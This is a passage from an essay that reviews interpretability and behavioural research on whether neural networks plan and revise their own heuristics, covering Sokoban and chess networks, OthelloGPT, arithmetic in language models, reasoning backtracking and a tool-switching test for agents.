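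The researchers judged planning by behaviour. A planner should benefit from more time to compute, so they made trained networks wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level. This improved performance on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 per cent. Performance fell by only 3.5 per cent when levels had seven boxes, a mild distribution shift. A version with nine layers, trained on medium levels, solved 80 per cent of a harder set that the researchers had built from levels another network repeatedly failed to solve.

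However, extra boxes don't make any of the network's rules wrong, since a box in a corner is still stuck. These tests therefore required none of the five operations on heuristics (selecting, suppressing, rewriting, generating or retargeting them).

Two groups later studied the internal activity of networks of this design. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict, for each square, whether the agent would next push a box off it and in which direction. Together, these predictions trace a route for every box. A second probe predicted the agent's own path in the same way. Both probes predicted far better from the network's activity than from the raw board.

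Bush and colleagues read these routes repeatedly to see how a plan formed. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the network began with an obvious route that was impossible, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes mainly from examples like this, so it is weaker than the evidence that the plans exist. When the researchers made the network wait five steps, the routes matched its later moves more closely.

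They also built levels with a short path and a long one, where the agent normally took the short path. They changed the network's activity to mark the short path as one the agent would never take and to point the agent towards the long one. When they made this change in the last layer, the agent took the long path in 98.8 per cent of cases, compared with 27.8 per cent for random changes of similar size. When they tried to make the agent push a box the long way round, it did so in 80.6 per cent of cases, compared with 4.1 per cent for random changes.

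Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on difficult standard levels. Their probe could predict box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. To intervene, they made the smallest change to the activity *h* that would raise the probe's score to a chosen level *α*:

$$h'=h+\frac{\max(0,\ \alpha-w\cdot h)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

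This changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3 per cent of cases. It tended to fail when the intended push would obviously have left a box stuck. If a case counts as a success when any of the three alternative directions worked, the figure rises to 82.5 per cent.

When researchers forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped interfering, it usually found a better plan and followed it. The network could therefore correct a plan after a disturbance, but this doesn't show that it could correct the rules it used for planning, because those rules had been right all along.

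Bush and colleagues also show examples from unfamiliar levels, including some where walls appear and disappear during play. The network replanned around the new walls. Changing walls are a larger distribution shift than extra boxes, but each wall appeared in the network's input, and its rule that walls block boxes still held.

### Walking in circles to think

Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, usually in the first five steps of a level, even though each step carried a 0.1-point penalty. The agent's plans were worse than usual when it started to circle, and they improved faster while it did so. Making the network wait for six steps at the start removed about 75 per cent of the early circles. When the researchers trained new networks with a "do nothing" action that carried a smaller penalty, these networks replaced many of their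 circles with waiting.

We can compare this with the value of computation. The agent loses 0.6 points by circling for six steps and gains 10 by finishing a level, so circling is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than 6 percentage points. The threshold is lower if we also count the penalties the agent accumulates in a level it can't finish. The network learned through reinforcement learning to use moves for thinking, without any explicit reward for doing so.

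Circling is a form of meta-level control, since it affects how much computation the network does before it commits to a push. It doesn't change the heuristics, so it isn't one of the five operations. The researchers observed it on levels of the usual size and type.

A separate test on larger levels required replacing the network's output stage, which could handle only the original size. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than the training levels in both dimensions, and 221 of 486 that were no larger. Some of its planning therefore carried over to larger levels, though much less reliably.

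### Routes that suppress one another

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the network did not search by comparing several plans, because they could find neither multiple plans represented at once nor a mechanism for choosing between them. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues reported finding both, and worked out much of the planning process from the network's connections.

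The network has groups of units, called channels, that each cover the whole grid. If a "push right" channel is active at a square, the agent will push a box right when the box reaches that square. When the researchers erased the memory of the 59 channels that held routes, the success rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by only 10.5 per cent.

Each route starts as a little activity next to a box or target. Learned connections extend the route from square to square, and it turns when it can't continue straight. Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along the route and erases it, so another route can take over. When two routes would push the same box in different directions, the more active one suppresses the other. In one level, a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. One route quickly eliminated the other, but when the researchers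 cut the connections between the two directions, both stayed active.

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that this makes the network a mesa-optimiser. They have a good case by the usual definition, since the network builds competing routes towards a goal and selects between them. But it doesn't fully compare the routes' predicted rewards. Training penalises every step, yet the activity along a route doesn't represent its length. The network tends to select short routes because they usually connect a box to its target sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make the agent take a longer path.

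The network selects and suppresses candidate routes rather than heuristics, though the difference is smaller than it seems. An active unit in a "push right" channel works like the rule "if a box reaches this square, push it right", and the network created that rule during the level. The network therefore generates heuristics only in a very limited sense, because each such rule covers one square and is useless in the next level. The general rules for extending routes are in the weights, which don't change while the network plays.

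One test shows this limit. The researchers had trained the network on 10 × 10 grids and wanted it to solve a 40 × 40 level. They multiplied the strength of the connections that extend routes by 1.4, which kept longer routes stable, and the network solved the level. The researchers, rather than the network itself, rewrote the connections to handle the distribution shift.

The claim that nobody built in a planner also needs qualifying. The network applies the same connections at every square and runs the same layers repeatedly, which makes it well suited to extending routes across a grid. When Guez and colleagues used a recurrent network without the grid structure, it solved only 74 per cent of levels. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a non-recurrent network, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

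### A chess network that looks ahead

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that combines a neural network with a search procedure. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and studied only the network that proposes moves. It processes each position in a single pass through 15 layers. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't.

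Their main method was *activation patching*. They slightly altered a position, such as by removing a piece, so that the best move changed. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced the activity at one square with the activity at that square in the altered position. If this made the network less confident in the right move for the original position, the activity at that square must have mattered.

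Patching the square where the player's *second* move would land, in the tenth layer, had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent. The largest effect from any unrelated square was equivalent to a drop from 50 to about 37 per cent. A probe could identify the best second move with 92 per cent accuracy. One connection carried information from the second move's square back to the first move's square. In a substantial minority of puzzles, removing this connection greatly reduced the network's confidence.

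Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of the player's third and fourth moves inside a chess network, though the fourth was hard to detect. The effect varied greatly with the type of position. The network also seemed to consider alternative lines of play. When Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one line, the network often chose the other.

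This is good evidence for look-ahead, and perhaps for selecting between lines of play, but neither operates on heuristics. The puzzles followed the normal rules of chess, so they did not test what the network would do if one of its heuristics stopped working. Leela also had more help in training than the Sokoban networks. It learned to predict which moves a search procedure would examine most, so its look-ahead may partly imitate search.

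### When a heuristic overrules the look-ahead

The most relevant chess result concerns puzzles that Leela's network gets wrong. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's output stage to its earlier layers to see which move it would output if it stopped there. They often found that a middle layer gave the winning move and a later layer replaced it. They collected 8,648 of these cases, which they call forgotten puzzles.

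The network still looked ahead on the forgotten puzzles, where patching and probes gave similar though somewhat weaker results than on solved puzzles. But 87.3 per cent of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Its later layers increasingly favoured safe positions. When the researchers shifted its activity away from this preference, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

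This resembles the third of Ruthenis's kinds of interference, in which a heuristic overrides the planner's output. Here a preference for safe play suppresses the result of planning, whereas a meta-level mechanism would need to suppress the heuristic.

The steering result is not conclusive evidence of an override, because with the same change the network also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Making the network more aggressive therefore helps with puzzles in general, probably because so many require sacrifices, and doesn't only remove an override. The exact mechanism behind the safety preference also remains unidentified.

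The last layer greatly improves ordinary play. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the full network had a rating of 2268, while the version without the last layer had 1670. Training therefore favored letting the later layers override the earlier ones.

The forgotten puzzles were probably unlike anything in training, so they involve a distribution shift. Sandmann and colleagues checked what the training procedure would have rewarded in these positions, and its search put an average of 93.1 per cent of its weight on the winning move. The network's heuristic was therefore wrong for these positions even though the objective was right. If the network had a meta-level mechanism for detecting such conflicts, it should have intervened here.

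Leela's network, however, had little chance to do so. It receives one position, outputs one move and keeps no memory of the result, so it can't learn from a failed move. It could detect the mistake only by checking the move's consequences in its remaining layers. Another part of the network estimates who will win, and when the researchers gave it the positions after each move, its estimates favoured the winning move in 97 per cent of forgotten puzzles. The network therefore contained the knowledge needed to correct the heuristic but didn't use it to correct the move.

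### The cheese and the corner

Goal misgeneralisation also occurs in a maze-solving network that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a piece of cheese. In the version that *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines, the cheese was always in the top-right part of the maze during training. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes went to the top-right corner instead.

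The researchers tried to predict the network's choice from features of each maze, and found several channels that tracked the cheese's position. They could manipulate these channels separately, with different effects. They describe the network as pursuing several goals, which fits shard theory better than the idea of an agent with one fixed goal.

The result comes from a real distribution shift, since the cheese had moved. But it doesn't show the network selecting between heuristics in the sense that matters here. An attraction to cheese and an attraction to the corner can compete, with the stronger one winning in each maze, without any further process adjusting them. Researchers can try to redirect the network's existing route-finding by changing a channel so that it represents cheese in another place, but this retargeting would again come from outside the network.

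### Local rules in the Othello network

Othello is a board game in which a player captures a line of the opponent's tiles by placing a tile at the end of it. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a transformer trained to predict legal next moves from records of Othello games. Its training data did not include the rules or the board. Probes could still recover the state of the board from the transformer's activations, and changing those activations could change the moves it predicted.

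According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), over 99 per cent of OthelloGPT's moves are legal, and the network first updates the board, then uses it to find legal moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* argues that the network probably keeps its internal board accurate by applying many independent rules, each covering a small area. The researchers couldn't rule out that it also uses a single compact algorithm. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* tests rules of roughly this form: if a certain number of one player's tiles lie in a given direction, followed by a particular tile of the other player's, the first player's tiles flip.

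A full set would need 1,036 such rules, one for each way to choose a line's direction and its two ends, with at least one tile between them, on an 8 × 8 board. These rules would cover every position, although 64 squares that can each be empty, black or white have about 3 × 10³⁰ possible arrangements. This supports the earlier objection to counting one rule for each situation.

One commenter on the post thought this might be close to the best the network's design allows, because a transformer can't reuse a single routine as freely as the Sokoban network can. Another commenter suggested looking for grokking, in case longer training would replace the rules with a general algorithm.

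The Othello network shows that an accurate world model can consist of heuristics, without a generator. It shows none of the five operations, and it isn't much of an agent, because it was trained to predict legal moves rather than to win. These studies kept the ordinary rules of Othello, so they don't show what would happen to the network's local rules if the game changed.

### An experiment that would show revision

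In all these games, the networks applied learned rules to new positions. To show that a network revises its rules, an experiment would have to make one of them wrong and then check whether the network changed it. Sokoban would be a good place to start, because researchers already know which connections extend a route by one square at a time.

Suppose that in some levels, boxes slide until they hit something, and nothing on the screen shows this in advance. The first push sends the box farther than planned. A network that can only replan will find a new route from there, but it will still plan as if each push moves a box one square. If ten pushes in the level would cause a slide, it might misjudge all ten, while a network that revises its rule might misjudge one or two. The network that revises its rule should also change its plans for boxes it hasn't touched, and a probe could detect this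 before the next push.

The existing Sokoban networks would probably fail a test with sliding boxes, because boxes always moved the same way in their training. Researchers would first have to train a recurrent network on many other changes, such as swapped controls or heavy boxes, as in the experiments on meta-reinforcement learning. That training would have to leave out sliding boxes, so that the network couldn't pass just by selecting a rule it had already learned.

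With the weights frozen, any revision would have to be in the network's activity. The researchers could look for activity that changes after a box first slides, then copy it into the network on a fresh level where no box has moved. If the network then planned for sliding boxes straight away, the copied activity would contain the revision. Erasing that activity in the original level should make the network plan as it did before the slide.

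Researchers could then determine which operation had occurred. If the network merely stopped extending routes by one square, it would have suppressed the old rule. If the old connections now accounted for sliding, it would have rewritten the rule, and if a separate rule for sliding had appeared, it would have generated one. Testing for retargeting would require a different change, such as rewarding the agent for clearing boxes off the targets, and then checking whether it used its old skill at planning pushes for the new goal.

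The forgotten puzzles suggest also varying how well established the old rule is. Researchers could train some networks on ordinary boxes for much longer before introducing any changes. If those networks needed many more slides before they adjusted, or never did, the mechanism would be too weak to override an established heuristic.

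## Evidence from language models

Text covers far more kinds of tasks than Sokoban or chess, so if varied training produces meta-level mechanisms, language models should be among the networks most likely to have them. Many of them write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets researchers see where a model drops one approach and tries another. But even these models seem to use a large collection of fixed heuristics for some simple tasks.

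### Arithmetic by narrow rules

A language model could in principle learn one method for adding any two numbers, as schoolchildren do. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They patched activity from one prompt into another, much as Jenner and colleagues did with chess positions. In Llama3-8B, the model they describe most fully, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to produce the right answer.

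Most of these neurons worked like narrow rules. One became active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and made numbers in that range more likely as the answer. Others responded to features such as an even first number. The researchers matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to such a rule.

Several rules together can give an answer that no single rule gives. Suppose one neuron supports results from 150 to 180, another supports results that end in 8, and a third supports results from 140 to 165 (the last two are invented). All three support the right answer, 158, while 148, 155 and 168 each get support from only two.

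When Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons for one type of rule, the model's accuracy on the problems those rules covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. The model still got many of them right because other rules supported the same answer. With no neurons disabled, the problems it got wrong had more relevant rules, on average, than those it got right, but the rules supported the right answer slightly less.

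The researchers also examined saved copies of another model, Pythia-6.9B, from different stages of training. The rules built up gradually and already accounted for most of the model's success in the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic. Unlike in grokking, there was no sign of a general method replacing them. The answer to a sum also never changes, and in Ku and colleagues' experiments that kind of stability usually led networks to rely on stored answers.

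*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) later reported a more compact mechanism. A group of 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B helps to add two numbers by placing them on circles, much like the rotation method in grokking. On a circle with a period of 10, for example, 14 and 24 have the same position because they end in the same digit. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) notes that the model uses the same mechanism for months and weekdays as well as ordinary sums. To find the month eight months after June, it adds 8 and 6 to get 14, which it then has to convert to February.

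The two accounts may overlap. A neuron that responds to even results looks like a separate heuristic, but it could also be reading the circle with a period of 2. The circles, too, are probably only part of the mechanism, since the researchers needed a strong intervention on them to change the model's answer. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) adds that largely independent groups of neurons handle the units, tens and hundreds, while other parts of the model probably handle carrying.

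Training on text full of dates could have built the connection between sums and months into the model's weights. In that case, the model isn't retargeting a skill at run time, even though using one skill for both looks a lot like retargeting. Even a fully general method for addition would be a fixed procedure, so resolving the dispute over how models add wouldn't show whether they can revise their rules.

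### Checking and backtracking

Models trained to reason at length provide better evidence of meta-level control. In the number game Countdown, the player combines given numbers with the four basic operations to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models of about 3 billion parameters on this game with the same reinforcement learning method. Both started with similar, low scores, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60 per cent and Llama-3.2-3B only about 30.

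Before this training, Qwen already checked its results and backtracked (gave up an approach after finding an error in it) much more often than Llama. To test whether this explained the difference, the researchers first trained Llama on a small set of worked examples that included these behaviours. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen.

Examples with wrong answers worked as well, if they contained the right behaviours. Examples that replaced the reasoning with filler of the same length left Llama at 30 to 35 per cent, so the benefit did not come from longer answers alone. Llama also caught up with Qwen after further training on mathematical text rich in these behaviours, but not after training on similar text that mostly lacked them.

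Gandhi and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviours that appear in successful attempts, the same point Turner made with his example of the unvisited blueberry. Llama rarely backtracked, so training had little backtracking to strengthen, even though backtracking could have roughly doubled its score. Greedy training can therefore fail to develop a useful form of control, though in this case a few examples were enough to fix the problem.

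Backtracking is closer to a meta-level mechanism than the Sokoban network's circling, because the model checks the result of one heuristic, rejects it and switches to another. But it usually leaves the first heuristic unchanged. A model that multiplies 8 by 35, rejects 280 as too high and tries something else may well start the next puzzle by multiplying again.

Checking could also be a single learned habit, such as comparing the result with the target after each attempt. Gandhi and colleagues did not test whether the models could catch a kind of error that was absent from training. Written reasoning also doesn't fully show whether a model is checking its work. Late in training, Qwen often stopped commenting on its attempts and tried one after another until it found a solution.

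### Learning when to use an ability

If reinforcement learning mostly amplifies existing behaviours, a model trained to reason may have learned little more than when to use them. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this on nine pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and a "thinking" model made from it by further training.

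The researchers sorted the sentences in each thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories by kind of step. For each category, they trained a vector, a pattern of activity that would push the base model towards that kind of step. They then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text. Wherever the thinking model would have written a different next token, they used the thinking model's activity to choose which vector to add.

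They measured how much of the difference between the two original models the hybrid recovered:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{hybrid}-\text{base}}{\text{thinking}-\text{base}}$$

Among the pairs whose thinking model was trained by reinforcement learning alone, the largest base model scored 61.1 per cent on a set of 500 maths problems, its thinking version 95.8 and the hybrid 81.8. The hybrid therefore closed about 60 per cent of the gap between the two. Across all four such pairs and three sets of problems, the hybrids closed about 76 per cent of the gap on average, although they were steered on only 5 to 12 per cent of tokens.

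The choice of step mattered. In two of these pairs, the full method recovered about 77 per cent on average, but adding vectors from randomly chosen categories recovered only 20 to 28 per cent. Adding random vectors made the base models perform worse.

Venhoff and colleagues report a much lower recovery, only 11 per cent, for *distillation*, in which a model learns to imitate another model's written reasoning. That figure seems to include a model trained by both methods, since the four purely distilled models average about 8 per cent. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation also teaches new ones.

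The word "mainly" matters because, on the two harder sets of problems, the hybrids recovered only 49 to 60 per cent of the gains for the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning, which leaves much of their improvement unexplained. The researchers acknowledge that the low figure for distillation may partly reflect a failure to find the right vectors.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking in a single distilled model. They ran its written reasoning through the base model, recorded the base model's activity about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, and subtracted the average activity to get a vector. Adding this vector to the distilled model made it backtrack much more often, but adding it to the base model had no such effect.

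A vector taken from the distilled model had no such effect on the base model either. The two vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction. The base model therefore seems to have already had a signal that something might need rechecking, which further training connected to backtracking. The signal is only part of the mechanism, because the distilled model sometimes backtracked without it and sometimes continued despite it.

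Venhoff and colleagues tested the same pair of models, and their hybrid's recovery for distillation was low, between −5.5 and 1.2 per cent. This may be partly because a vector can't trigger backtracking in a model that has the signal but has not learned the behaviour.

These studies are evidence of selection. In the hybrid, the researchers fixed a short list of all the possible pushes in advance, and the thinking model only determined which to use and when. Thane Ruthenis's critic expected agents to learn "heuristics about heuristics", and a learned tendency to check at the right moment fits that description well.

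A heuristic generator would have to produce a rule that isn't on the list. A reasoning model might do this in writing, by noting that it should always divide first in a given puzzle and then following that note. Selecting familiar steps in a new order could help it find a new rule. But none of these researchers tested whether models write such rules, or whether they keep following them when the rules conflict with an old habit.

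### When the usual answer is wrong

In a well-known puzzle, a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river one at a time without anything getting eaten. If the farmer has only the goat, one crossing is enough, but a language model that follows the familiar pattern will describe several. A model could make a similar mistake on a medical question that describes textbook appendicitis in a patient who had their appendix removed years ago.

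These questions resemble the water-jar puzzles that lead people to stick with a familiar method, but here the familiar answer is wrong. They are useful tests, but a right answer could come from a more specific rule, such as "no appendix, no appendicitis". A single question also provides no feedback, so it can't show whether a model changes its behaviour after a response stops working.

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists use to study flexibility in people, gives feedback. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) describes a version for language models, in which the model has to match cards by shape, colour or number without being told which one counts. After five right answers in a row, the rule changes without warning. A model that keeps matching by colour after colour has stopped being the rule is *perseverating*. Some cards fit more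 than one rule, so a right answer doesn't always reveal which rule is in force.

However, the model has only three rules to choose from, and it may have used the one it has to drop for only five cards. This is very different from dropping a jump rule that has worked thousands of times.

### Tools that stop working without notice

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, moved this kind of test to a setting closer to an agent's everyday work. Agents normally run in a *harness*, software that lets a model act and keeps a record of what it has done. Ye notes that earlier card-sorting studies, including one that claims human-level flexibility in its title, left out the tools and stored history that a harness provides.

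In the main experiment, an agent handled 90 requests to schedule meetings. It had 15 tools for finding a free time, divided into three groups that did the same job. Only one group worked at any moment, and the others returned a failure with no explanation. The first group worked for the first 15 requests and the second for the next 25. Ye then copied each run and continued it in three ways. In the control, the second group kept working. In another version, the first group started working again, and in the last, the third group worked for the first time.

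A request counted as complete if the agent used at least one working tool, consulted the other information it needed and took no forbidden action. The table gives the percentage of the next 25 requests that each model completed, averaged over 16 runs.

| Model | No change | First group works again | Third group works for the first time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| mimo-v2.5 | 100 | 99 | 60 |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 94 | 75 | 66 |
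| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 80 | 74 | 39 |
| gpt-5.5 | 98 | 100 | 87 |

Every model did worse when it had to find a group of tools that had never worked before. Because the control runs had the same history, the change in tools probably caused most of this drop. Most models handled the return of the first group much more easily, perhaps because they were still using some of its tools.

The agents often fell into fixed routines within a few requests. After a change, mimo-v2.5 and gemini-3.5-flash-lite called the same combination of groups on every request in 66 per cent of the periods Ye examined. The figure was 50 per cent for deepseek-v4-pro and 9 per cent for gpt-5.5.

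In one run, deepseek-v4-pro used the first group from the start and kept using it after both changes. When the third group became the working one, the agent tried two of its usual tools, wrote "All failed", and took a meeting time from a time-zone tool that happened to list some. It did much the same for all 25 requests. The workaround produced a plausible draft each time, which may be why the agent never looked further.

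In another run, mimo-v2.5 responded to the same change by making many more calls to the two groups it already used, and never tried the third. Unlike deepseek-v4-pro, it detected a problem, but it attributed the failures to everyone being busy that morning rather than to its tools, and drafted an email asking for other days.

A failure with no explanation is ambiguous, so Ye reran part of the test with a message that the tool was temporarily unavailable. The message made almost no difference to how well gpt-5.5 and deepseek-v4-pro directed their calls to the working group, though the samples were small and Ye did not try it on mimo-v2.5.

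Not all the failures involved a strong habit. By the end of the second group's period, deepseek-v4-pro had settled on that group in 12 of 16 runs and gemini-3.5-flash-lite in 10. When these runs later missed the third group, they almost always went back to the second, which is perseveration in the usual sense. But mimo-v2.5 had settled on the second group in only two runs, so its main difficulty was finding a reliable routine rather than leaving one.

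After the change to the third group, the strongest models instead called several groups of tools. gpt-5.5 usually called the working tools along with others that failed, and completed most requests even though only about a quarter of its calls went to the right group. Extra calls did not lower the completion rate, so the agent had little reason to stop making them. In six runs, claude-opus-4.8 completed 99 per cent of requests after the same change. When the first group later started working again, claude-opus-4.8 sent 97 per cent of its calls there.

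Calling every group is a sensible way to handle unreliable tools, but it also lets an agent succeed without suppressing its old routine. In this test, finding the working group is therefore less clear evidence of a meta-level mechanism than missing it is of a failure to adapt.

### A rule supplied from outside

Ye then added an instruction to reuse whichever tool had just worked and to switch to another group as soon as one failed. To compare the results, Ye used a stricter score,

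$$\Phi=\prod_{k=1}^{K}s_k$$

where *s*ₖ is the share of calls that went to the working group after the *k*th change. An agent that sends half its calls to the right group after each of two changes scores 0.25, even if it completes every request.

With the instruction, gpt-5.5's average score rose from 0.14 to 0.86, and deepseek-v4-pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. The other two models' scores barely changed, from 0.13 to 0.15 for mimo-v2.5 and from 0.25 to 0.32 for gemini-3.5-flash-lite. In one run with the instruction, deepseek-v4-pro had been using only the second group. When that group failed, the agent tried the first group and then the third within a single request, and used only the third from then on.

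So two of the models could already select the right tools, but often didn't unless someone told them when to switch. This fits the idea that training can leave a model with an ability it doesn't use at the right time. It also means that a developer supplied the most important part of the meta-level control, the rule for when to switch. Each model's weights determined whether it could follow that rule, and the other two models mostly failed to.

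An earlier version of *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) reports a test in which deepseek-v4-pro was told to vary its tools and avoid fixating on any of them. It used about twice as many different tools as when it was told to follow successes, but it did not consistently make more calls to the group of tools that worked. The useful instruction was the one to follow successes, which linked the choice of tool to results.

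Tool descriptions can also change an agent's routine. In a test with five groups of cloud-storage tools, gpt-5.5 called all five on each request when the descriptions presented the groups as parts of one service, but 1.15 on average when they presented them as competing providers. Gemini-3.5-flash-lite also narrowed its choice, but usually settled on a group that didn't work.

In all these tests, the agent could see every tool from the beginning. When it dropped one group of tools for another, it was selecting and suppressing tools it already had. It would need to do more if none of its tools worked and it had to invent another way to arrange the meeting.

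### Discovering the rules of new environments

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark comes closer to testing this, because an agent has to discover the rules of unfamiliar environments by acting in them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve all the environments, but the best models scored below 1 per cent. That result doesn't show how well newer models adapt.

An agent could get a high score by working out new rules and planning with them, by recognising that an environment resembles others from its training and selecting a procedure that worked there, or by systematically trying actions until something helped. The score alone wouldn't show which mechanism the agent used, so researchers would need an experiment like the proposed Sokoban test with sliding boxes.

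A score can also depend on more than the model. For example, a harness might save an agent's earlier observations and show them to the model again when they become relevant. This could help the agent revise its rules, but the help would come from the developers who built the harness, not from anything the model learned in training.

Memory files make it even harder to tell whether a model developed a mechanism for revising its rules or its developers supplied one. Suppose developers instruct a scheduling agent to reflect after every failure and save what it learns. It writes "the calendar tools no longer work, use the slot finder" in a file that it reads each morning. The agent now has a lasting new rule, although its weights haven't changed. The model had to work out what to write, but the developers decided when it would reflect and gave it somewhere to keep the result. If someone deletes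 the file, the agent may go back to the calendar tools.
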